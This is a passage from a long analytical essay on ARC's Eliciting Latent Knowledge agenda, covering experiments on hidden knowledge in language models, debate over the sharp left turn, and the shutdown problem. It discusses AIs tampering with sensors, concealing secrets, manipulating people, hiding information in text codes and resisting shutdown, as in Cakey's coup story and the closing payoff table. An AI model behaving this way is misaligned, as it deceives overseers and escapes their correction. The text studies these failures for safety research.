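In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC answered that the plan had changed. ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as brute facts. It now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting and accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. For example, a chess program's structure should be enough to calculate how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning. One explanation of a network, about as large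 as the network itself, should help answer typical questions about it, so nobody would have to choose which behaviours to explain.

This answers the worry about where to draw the line, at least for games and simulations. The researcher acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. In return, ARC can't excuse a failure to explain a closed system, such as a chess program, by calling the behaviour a brute fact. The researcher also conceded that there was still real work to do on models that learn from real-world data. Another commenter from ARC had already come to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid that work. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond.

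### Progress or retreat?

Each time ARC replaced its problem statement, it became easier to tell whether ARC had succeeded. ELK required people to judge whether a model "knows" something, whereas anyone can now compare an estimate with the average of a huge number of runs. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC previously had no benchmark for its estimates, and ARC credits the new target with leading it to the details that made the MLP algorithm accurate. The target has changed how ARC works and led to theorems, which is some progress.

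The problems that replaced ELK also moved away from the original worry. An untrained network has no latent knowledge to elicit. Anomaly detection, the successor closest to ELK, still has no exact statement, and the successor with theorems doesn't yet address tampered cameras. The record so far would look much the same if ARC had chosen problems only because they were solvable. Researchers' optimism about their own approach doesn't help show whether it did, but the next few results could.

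The most informative result would be a mechanistic estimate for a trained network, even a small one, that matches sampling at a range of budgets, especially if ARC had named the network and the accuracy beforehand. A written conjecture about anomaly detection would restore part of the link to ELK, and other people could try to refute the conjecture. Further successes with random objects would be less informative, because ARC could probably go on finding solvable cases for years without learning whether trained networks are among them. It has already published another set of these results, on what it calls expectations of random products.

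In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for trained models, even ones that learn from real-world data. If ARC fails, he sees a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The 10% concerns a different goal from his earlier 50% for ELK and has a time limit, so it does not revise that estimate. The newer forecast is more useful to an outsider because it comes with something like a deadline. If ARC has made no headway on trained networks by the second half of 2027 and just names another successor problem, a reader will have good reason to call that a retreat.

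### Giving the problem to an AI system

Until recently, the usual evidence that a problem was hard was that capable people had tried and failed to solve it. AI systems have weakened this evidence, at least in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, had been open for decades before an AI system refuted it in 2026.

Some problems evidently stay open only because nobody has thought of the right example. Anyone with a precisely stated problem can now test its tractability with little effort by giving it to a strong model many times. A solution shows that the problem is tractable, but failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, particularly when the next model may be considerably better.

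A test of tractability depends on being able to recognise a solution. A computer can easily check a proof written in a formal language, so a model can fail most of the time and still be very useful, because people can discard the failures. A proposed strategy for ELK has no such checker, so somebody has to read it, work out what it would do, and look for a case that breaks it. Hundreds of plausible strategies from a model would burden ARC, and the best of them might go unnoticed.

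ARC's 2026 estimation contest is probably the closest that alignment theory has come to such a test. In 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for solving either of two self-contained problems about filling in missing entries of a matrix, and received useful submissions but no complete solution. The 2026 contest concerns a problem closer to the centre of its agenda, and ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked. It wanted to see how much they could contribute now that people can make progress on some of its core problems by improving a score. AIcrowd describes the contest as partly a test of how far this approach can go.

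A score has to measure the right thing, and one difficulty for the organisers was cheating. The contest limits how many arithmetic operations an entry may use, and ARC warned from the start that entrants could trick the program that counts them. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned all computation outside that program and had people review suspicious entries that automated checks could not resolve.

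The second difficulty is harder to fix with rules. ARC wants mechanistic methods, but the score measures accuracy for a given amount of computation, and no program can test whether a method is mechanistic. Sampling did well in the first phase because the score doesn't penalise it. An AI system can climb the leaderboard by itself, but a person still has to decide whether the winning entry explains anything. ARC therefore awards separate prizes for the best algorithmic ideas at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimised by language models.

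Christiano expects this difference to persist for a while. ARC was hiring someone to lead its automation in 2026, yet he warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. If so, AI systems will first make progress on the parts of alignment theory that people have already turned into a theorem or a score. The other parts may look intractable by comparison, when the obstacle is that nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

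## Does precision keep the important part of the question, or only narrow it?

ELK leaves out much of what alignment theorists usually work on, and Christiano and colleagues list the omissions themselves. They don't address the complexity or incoherence of human values, or the incentives of powerful optimisers, which are systems that search very hard for whatever scores well. They don't look for milder forms of optimisation that would exploit a flawed measure less. They don't clarify agency or corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Other researchers have also tried to state the corrigibility problem precisely. Christiano and colleagues also don't design a philosophically competent reasoner, choose a decision theory, specify counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened if something had been different) or even define honesty.

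*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls its problem, ELK, a narrow slice of alignment, but also a good candidate for the part that contains all the real difficulty. Both descriptions can be right only if the omitted problems are easier, avoidable, or come up again in solving ELK. The report says some of them are likely to come up again.

### Narrow elicitation and what it misses

Narrow ELK, which is limited to straightforward questions, is meant to check why a scene looks normal. Suppose a predicted video shows healthy people living ordinary lives. The simple explanation is that the AI looked after them and the camera kept working. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each of these other cases, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. An honest reporter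 must not give the simple explanation when it is false, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead.

Christiano and colleagues show the limit of this with two examples. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced him. The reporter is allowed to say "randomness", because people never had a better explanation for such an answer. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and the machines make Bob say "Paris". The reporter is not allowed to say that he learned the answer at school, because people did have that explanation and it is now false.

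Subtle manipulation is like the random number. Suppose a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides to spend their life making paperclips. They can look back at how they changed their mind and find nothing wrong. The narrow reporter can't help, because it doesn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

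One hope is that an AI could handle manipulation without detecting it. Suppose a person could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference between them beforehand. If 999 would have left the person thinking that paperclips are a waste of metal, the AI can discount the one version of the person who loves them. But this averaging can go wrong. If 999 of 1,000 possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the average would mostly reflect the opinions of people who had gone mad. The AI would therefore have to give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to.

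This requires the AI to say what people would have concluded if they had seen certain advertisements, so it needs counterfactuals after all. The authors think it fairly plausible that counterfactuals will remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow ELK.

### The cake-making AI

Why would such a narrow problem be important? Christiano and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly story. The best way to train an extremely intelligent AI turns out to be having it bake cakes and scoring each from 1 to 10. The resulting system, Cakey, eventually stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. People would like to have what Cakey knows without building something that wants what Cakey wants. The plan has four steps:

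1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Use ELK to translate those instructions, which might amount to "run this physics simulation", into concepts people care about, such as whether someone is alive.
3. Have the assisted person use this knowledge to score predicted futures.
4. Train a new AI on the scores.

In the scoring step, a person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks the one they would most trust to decide, so no one has to judge the distant future. For instance, they would prefer a version who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The AI predicts whom that version would pick, and so on down a long chain, until the last delegate judges the action. Small mistakes could add up along the chain, but the paper points out that people already take this risk by changing a little every day. According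 to the paper, the AI also doesn't have to predict future people's wishes in detail, because it mostly needs to keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they have worked out what they want.

This is why the paper suggests that narrow questions might be enough. Choosing a delegate requires only mundane facts, and something has already gone wrong if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and well.

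The authors describe the plan as rough and see many possible problems in every step. After looking at the more obvious ones, they believe translation contains much of the difficulty. A reader can ask what an ELK solution would be worth if some other step failed.

| Step | What the authors say about it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learn Cakey's knowledge | They expect problems but haven't worked through them all | People could still question an ordinary system about its plans, as in the SmartVault |
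| Translate it (ELK) | They know no method that works in the worst case | People would be following instructions they can't interpret |
| Score futures | Their procedure is neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable | People could still reject plans that involve faked videos, but would lack a safe way to rank the rest |
| Train on the scores | The new AI may behave well in training and catastrophically afterwards | The scores would be right, but the AI wouldn't pursue them |

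The case in the last row is the most worrying because the authors say it could happen even if people carried out the plan perfectly. The authors expect the techniques that solve ELK to help here too. In both cases, training has to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same loss, but this similarity does not yet amount to a method.

ELK could also be useful without most of this plan. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* briefly explains that ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. When people know everything the AI knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. When people know less than the AI, ELK would supply the missing facts. One commenter said that a more ambitious version of ELK would need only a very simple system around it. By the same reasoning, the narrow version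 leaves a great deal for the rest of the system to do.

### Soares's objection and Christiano's reply

In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of alignment*. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. His previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, argued that working out how to aim such a system at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it, and that almost nobody was working on this.

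Soares based his account of ELK on the views of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals he discussed. In this account, a reporter watches an AI during training, and as soon as the AI starts to contemplate deception, training corrects it. Soares saw two problems:

- The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans' sudden gains in technology accumulated in culture and not in genes, so evolution had no quick way to correct what people did with them. Gradient descent might likewise have no quick way to correct the AI.
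- The AI's concepts might outrun the reporter. Someone scanning mammal brains throughout evolution might decode the visual cortex and feel they were doing well, until one species invented language and began to think about topology.

To keep up, the reporter would have to be very capable itself, and people would then need to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. Soares concluded that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

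Christiano replied in the comments that this was too vague to help. He wanted to discuss a particular computation the AI might be running and why the reporter would lose track of it. He listed four ways an AI might improve other than through gradient descent: it might search for good policies internally, its habits of thought might compete with one another, it might reason about how to think better, or it might deploy new algorithms. He agreed that some of these pose real problems. With internal search, for example, people can't align the search directly, so training must somehow teach the AI to align it, but he saw no reason this should be impossible.

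On the second problem, Christiano explained that ARC usually thinks about one small step of training at a time. Given a good reporter before the step, the task is to find a good one after it. He thought Soares was either repeating the first objection or just saying that ELK might be unsolvable.

Another commenter, apparently from ARC, said that Soares had misdescribed ELK. According to the commenter, people can't rely on ELK to ask an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know, and ELK wasn't meant to solve the sharp left turn. The commenter corrected Soares but conceded much of his point, which was that the plan doesn't address that problem.

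One reader gave the kind of example Christiano had asked for, in which a language model with frozen parameters writes notes to itself, tests its ideas, and uses the results to write better prompts. The whole system could become much more capable without further training, while the reporter, also frozen, did not improve. This is no longer unusual, since AI agents now routinely keep notes. The reporter could still see the model's activations while the model read its notes, but it would also have to translate ideas the model had learned from them. A builder and a breaker could work on this case. It supports Soares's first objection, and also Christiano's view that objections become more useful when someone makes them concrete.

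### The premise they disagree about

The strongest argument for Soares's position is that the failures people can describe today are a biased sample, because people describe the kinds of thinking they understand, while the danger comes from kinds nobody has seen. John Wentworth argued in the comments that if the hard part is turning the problem into a faithful concrete one, then a method that starts from concrete problems fails automatically. He also argued that researchers should take notice when similar obstacles defeat many different plans, even before anyone can state those obstacles exactly.

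Christiano's best reply is that nobody has seen a strategy overcome all the known problems and then fail because of the sharp left turn. Existing strategies fail for more basic reasons. He asked only for someone to say where in a plan the problem would appear and how it would defeat a particular approach, not for formal definitions. He compared his critics to a sceptic who tells a cryptographer to stop defending against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. But he accepted that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no concrete story of how.

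Soares and Christiano disagree about whether the computations nobody can yet describe are much worse for ELK than the ones people can describe. Soares expects they are. Christiano won't assume it without an argument. There is no direct evidence either way, and other researchers were divided. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Rohin Shah thought a sharp left turn unlikely and preferred to work on the scenarios he did expect.

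Christiano's attitude seems better for choosing what to work on next, because a researcher can't do much with a difficulty that has no examples. Soares's seems better for deciding how far to trust a finished solution, because a training strategy that handles every case people can invent might still fail in one that nobody thought of.

### Shared problems and independent thinking

A popular problem statement might also narrow the field by drawing everyone towards the same question. The contest entrant who reviewed the ELK report was somewhat sympathetic to this worry. A commenter on Soares's post described a broader version, in which experts come to believe their research area must be good and tractable because their salaries and standing depend on it. A prize contest could encourage this, since it attracts people who accept the question and pays them for answering it.

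However, ELK also gave its critics something definite to disagree with. Soares could name the step he distrusted, and *Implications of automated ontology identification*, which casts doubt on whether ELK is solvable, began as a response to ARC's request for feedback. Six weeks of shared attention probably did the field little harm, but the harm could be large if most grants and jobs went to people working on one formulation. Nobody has measured how much independent work ELK displaced, or how many of its newcomers would otherwise have done no alignment research.

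Christiano and colleagues give a more direct defence of starting with one concrete problem. They argue that it is much harder to solve a problem, or even to predict what a solution should provide, before facing a situation that requires one. For example, their treatment of manipulation requires a particular kind of counterfactual, about what the same person would have concluded after a different advertisement. They knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so someone who set out to define counterfactuals in general might have missed this case. But the definition is useful only if the plan that depends on it is sound.

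### Three ways to narrow a question

Researchers can narrow a question by isolating a part that the whole depends on, starting with an easier case, or substituting a different question. These have different consequences, and a formulation can do more than one of them.

When a precise problem isolates one part of a larger question, a reader can check whether any serious plan for the whole could succeed without that part, and whether anyone could solve the part by itself. ELK does fairly well on the first check. Christiano and colleagues report that optimists about alignment either expect ELK to be easy in practice or intend to use only weaker AI systems, on tasks that people can break down and check, until those systems help find something better. They had met nobody who expected ELK to be a real problem and was content to leave it unsolved. But neither plan needs a solution for the worst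 case, and the second doesn't need a solution to ELK at all.

The second check is inconclusive. ELK keeps human values out of the training data by asking only factual questions. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* claims that such data can't show how people would extend their concepts to very unfamiliar situations, because their values guide how they do so. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns someone's dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is still a perfectly good diamond. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, where this example appears, suggests that a system needs to know what people value in a dog to see that knowing it is "healthy" is no longer enough. An owner could ask the narrow question of whether the dog will be able to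 eat, but only if they thought of it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* also tries to turn this doubt into a proof. Suppose a method learns from easy cases and produces a reporter that never wrongly says "yes" and correctly says "yes" in at least one new case. People could add that case to the easy ones and run the method again. Repeating this seems to extend a small set of factual examples to situations far beyond them, which looks too good to be true. But the write-up doesn't reach a formal contradiction, and commenters found gaps. The process might go on forever while adding only trivial cases, such as the same essay with more blank spaces at the end. A reporter could also label the strangest cases ambiguous, and the AI could then choose plans that avoid them. That is close to what ARC hopes for, but the reporter would have to classify the mirror-image dog as a strange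 case without doing the same for the mirror-image diamond.

Researchers who choose an easier case should be able to say what it leaves out and how the method would change once that is put back. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, instead of objects in real physics. ARC says that everything in it would apply just as well to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory. But a glider is an exact pattern of cells, while Christiano and colleagues say it is ambiguous which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. They suggest tracing the strawberry's ancestry to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. This is a reasonable way to extend the method to the harder case, but it adds a step that gliders don't need.

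The Bayes nets in the ELK report pass this test when used to reject a strategy, but they are weaker grounds for accepting one. Narrow ELK does badly as a first step. Christiano and colleagues recommend starting with it whatever the eventual goal, yet they think the approaches they explored probably couldn't handle a more ambitious version that detects subtle manipulation. If they are right, narrow ELK has to be sufficient for safety, and whether it is depends on the least developed parts of the plan.

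A precise problem statement can replace the original question with a different one. To test for this, a reader can imagine that someone has solved the problem as written, then check whether the original failure story could still happen. This is the first half of the two-way test for faithfulness, applied to one story at a time. The swapped diamond would no longer fool the owner, because the reporter would reveal the swap. The paperclip advertisement would still work as before. A sharp left turn might also still happen, if the reporter couldn't keep up with the AI's new abilities.

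ELK keeps the important part of the question for someone worried about tampered sensors, but for Soares it is largely a different question. Although the test can show which stories a solution would not address, people who disagree about which story is the main danger will still disagree about whether ELK kept the important part.

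## What is lost when a stated problem becomes an experiment?

An experimenter has to know the right answers to measure whether a method succeeds at eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but the ELK problem is about cases in which nobody knows them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that experiments on questions that human experts cannot answer are impractical, because there would be no ground truth for measuring progress. Researchers therefore replace the stated problem with a measurable task, called an operationalisation. They usually keep an answer key and hide it from the method they are testing.

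An experimental task can keep or drop each of four conditions in the original problem statement: people can't check the answer, the model's concepts may differ from theirs, the method must work in the worst case, and the method must add little to the cost of the model.

### Finding truth without labels

In an early experiment, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model takes to be true without giving the method any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No". A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, gives each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training adjusts the probe to minimise the average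 over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. In a smaller test that was closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, which might lead a model to give more wrong answers. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model apparently still had knowledge that its direct answers no longer reflected.

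However, many things besides truth meet CCS's consistency requirement. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and does the opposite otherwise. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

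This proves only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones training finds. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included what a character named Alice thought of each review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. These probes are much like ELK's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

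### Tampered sensors and planted mistakes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into Python code. Each example is a short program in which a list stands for the vault and holds a Diamond object. A protector and a robber change the list, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but other code makes all three measurements look normal. A model learns to predict the measurements, and a detector built from it has to tell vaults that still hold the diamond from those whose measurements were faked. The detector gets reliable labels only for simple programs in which no tampering succeeds.

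Four techniques beat the simple baselines on this task. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the results are close to those of a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that they are not. They also built three other datasets. One contains stories about an AI that must earn a profit and may deceive its auditors instead, and another contains programs that may pass all their tests and still be wrong. On the programs, no technique beat the simplest baselines. But the model was poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have known which programs were wrong. ELK concerns only what a model knows, so this failure is weak evidence about how well the techniques elicit knowledge.

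The technique that did best on the stories looks for signs that the measurements disagree. It relies on some tampering attempts failing and leaving traces, but in ELK's worst case the AI never fails visibly. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering themselves, and no model in their experiments learned to evade the detectors.

Mallen and colleagues used planted mistakes instead of tampering. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model with "Bob" in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high. For the main test, they trained a probe on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and used it on hard questions with "Bob", where the model's output is wrong and the probe has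 had no labels.

The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. The best probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were not harder than those in training. A version of the anomaly detection that ARC later considered for ELK distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

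These results are encouraging because the probes recovered the truth in contexts where the model had learned to output something else. But the planted errors were shallow, since Mallen and colleagues mostly used a light form of fine-tuning that changes few of a model's weights. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The drop is small, but it suggests that how researchers plant an error affects how easily they can recover the truth.

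### Harder tests for the same methods

Later unsupervised methods did better on standard tests. In *internal coherence maximisation*, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a set of examples, then repeatedly relabels each part after training on the rest, while removing contradictions. A model trained on the resulting labels can match one trained on the correct answers when the training set is small.

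Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests are too kind. Their experiments covered CCS, a cheaper relative of internal coherence maximisation, and probes trained on easy questions, using data with three awkward properties that real tasks are likely to have:

- **Something more noticeable than truth.** Some prompts for school maths problems mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. On political statements, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.
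- **Few or no bad examples.** In a set of computer commands, 50%, 99% or all of the training examples were safe. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set, partly because they noticed the length of the answer, and often did worse on the others.
- **Questions without an answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, hoping that the methods would be unsure about the opinions. Many methods were at least as confident about them as about the maths, and one ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

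No method did reliably well on any of the three tests. Combining several probes, or training one on both easy labels and consistency, helped only sometimes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, warns that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use until it became catastrophic, because people turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to compare against. The study doesn't cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, so even these tests are easier than ELK.

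### Models that keep secrets

Other researchers train models to hide something. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "Taboo" model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word does not appear in the model's training data or prompt, so the model must infer it from the hints it learns to give. Their larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added a model that follows an encoded instruction without revealing it and one that acts as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

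A weaker language model then acts as an auditor and guesses the secret. In the harder tests, the prompts ask for the secret directly and the model usually refuses, so its response doesn't help the auditor. The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, which doesn't require looking inside the model. This and a similar method, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and for gender. Tools that read activations helped less, although an auditor using them usually did better than one who saw only the conversation. Every method largely failed on Taboo.

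Cywiński and colleagues explain that a Taboo model can refuse with little trace of its secret word in its activations. They also found that, in an earlier draft, training on a few narrow examples had biased the Taboo and gender models' activations towards the secret all the time, which made the tools that read activations look unrealistically good. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed much of this advantage. An experimenter who missed this bias would have reported a success that came from how the secret was planted.

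Secret-keeping also changes the problem. A Taboo model has learned not to say a particular ordinary English word, whereas ELK's predictor hasn't learned to conceal anything. Having the Taboo model finish the sentence "My secret is:" can reveal the word, but this technique would not help with a human simulator.

### Training a model to read another model

Newer methods come closer to building ELK's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read and trains on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" and the task of predicting the words just before or after those that produced the activations. This closely follows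 the baseline strategy in the ELK report.

On the secret-keeping models, an oracle scored 59% for the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On Taboo, it found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. It had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so it had to generalize well beyond its training. Training an oracle took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build such models.

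Other researchers found the oracles hard to rely on. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test of 77 queries about how a model was solving maths, physics and logic problems, in which another AI model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. The related paper *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles confidently make things up when pressed for detail, and attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and paraphrases it. An oracle that does this resembles the human simulator, because it recovers the evidence and then answers as any reader of that evidence could.

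Some of this is fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changes the training data, partly to stop rewarding text inversion, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and invented detail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that an oracle can leave out a concept that is present in the activations, a failure that looks harder to notice. The blind spot depends on the concept used in the oracle's training. If such an oracle raises no alarm, a user can't conclude that there was nothing to report.

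Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use two copies of a model. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate recovery. Many entrants in the ELK prize contest proposed something very similar, and ARC's counterexample was that the text could carry information in a hidden code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related argument that an explanation can pass the reconstruction test without being right.

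The Taboo results are nevertheless good evidence that these descriptions contain more than paraphrase. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers, without retraining them, to twelve models that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Models with different secrets received the same user message, so a verbalizer that only paraphrased that message would have described those models the same way. These percentages aren't comparable with the oracle's 21%, which is the share of correct answers to a single question.

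*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and describes the difference. This recovered the secret word for most Taboo models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message, where there is no conversation to paraphrase. The method did worse than the best existing methods at identifying what kind of harmful advice a model had been trained on. It also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the secret. ELK's predictor has no such copy, because it learns about tampering in the same training that makes it useful.

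A model can also report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona inside the model to reveal what the main persona knows, on the theory that a model has better access to its own states than an outside decoder. Models have been found to explain their own internals better than other models do, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation than introspection. A model already works in its own internal format, while another model has to learn to convert it, so the advantage is not evidence of introspection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to state the value of a particular neuron at a particular word. Anyone with access to the model can look up that number, so the task is easy to score but removes almost all of ELK's difficulty.

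### What a high score shows

| Experiment | People can't check the answer | The model's concepts differ from ours | Must hold in the worst case | Small extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Simulated by withholding all labels | No | No. Irrelevant features can replace truth | Yes. A small probe and two runs per question |
| Roger and colleagues | Simulated by withholding labels for complex cases | No. The diamond is a named Python object | No. No model tries to evade detection | Yes. A probe or some fine-tuning |
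| Mallen and colleagues | Simulated by withholding labels for hard questions | No | No. Scores are averages | Yes. A small probe |
| Canavan and colleagues | Simulated, with some questions that have no answer | No | Partly. The data are chosen to cause failures | Yes. Probes or prompts |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Simulated. The researchers plant the secret | No. Secrets are words, instructions or gender | No | Yes. The best method is a prompt |
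| Karvonen and colleagues | Simulated with the same planted secrets | No | No. Most Taboo words stay hidden | Yes. 10 to 90 GPU hours |

A high score on these tasks shows that a model's activations can contain a truth that its output doesn't, and that a method that takes little compute can sometimes read it. This was not obvious in 2021, and it removes one reason to despair about ELK. The better tests also rule out particular bad reporters. In the Alice and Bob experiment, a probe that copied Bob's opinions would have scored badly, because Mallen and colleagues knew Bob was wrong.

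But the researchers could rule out only imitation of people who know less than they do. The breaker's reply about a better observer therefore works against every experiment in the table, since a reporter that imitates the researchers would get a perfect score. *MechELK* (2026), for example, reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. Somebody had to know the right answers to calculate that figure, so it can't show how the method would perform where nobody knows them. For facts that eventually come out, a stricter check would be to run the test before anyone knows the answers.

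Under the worst-case standard, failures are more informative than successes. "Banana" and "Shed" are enough to reject CCS as a solution to ELK, however well it does on ordinary reviews, whereas no average score could establish that a method always works. Experiments can therefore supply the counterexamples that a breaker looks for, provided that the model has the knowledge the method fails to find. Friedl and colleagues call for more such experiments, including stress tests of elicitation methods on models with hidden knowledge.

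The condition about concepts is the one that all six experiments drop. Their models' internal concepts may well be strange, but the questions concern sentiment, arithmetic, labelled diamonds and common English words, which the models learned about from human text or code. None of the scores would change much if ontology identification turned out to be impossible. An experiment could restore part of this condition by using the ELK report's Game of Life example. Researchers could train a predictor on the individual cells, train a reporter using only what the grid's imaginary inhabitants can see, and then ask the reporter about objects in cases those inhabitants would misjudge. They could still check its answers by looking at the cells.

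## What became of other precisely stated alignment problems?

ELK alone can't show what usually happens to a stated problem. Two other problems have traceable histories. The shutdown problem, from 2015, is how to build an AI agent that lets people switch it off. The obfuscated arguments problem, from 2020, concerns a plan to train AI systems by having them debate each other.

### An agent with an off-switch

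An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can usually achieve more by running for longer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a goal that would remove this reason. They assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, which means that it gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. The agent has a shutdown button and should meet at least five conditions:

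1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. If it builds other agents, they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets its normal utility if they don't press the button, and a separate payoff for shutting down if they do. This payoff is hard to choose. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but its normal work will then be worth only 9.

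| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 | Resists shutdown |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves the button alone |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 | Seeks shutdown |

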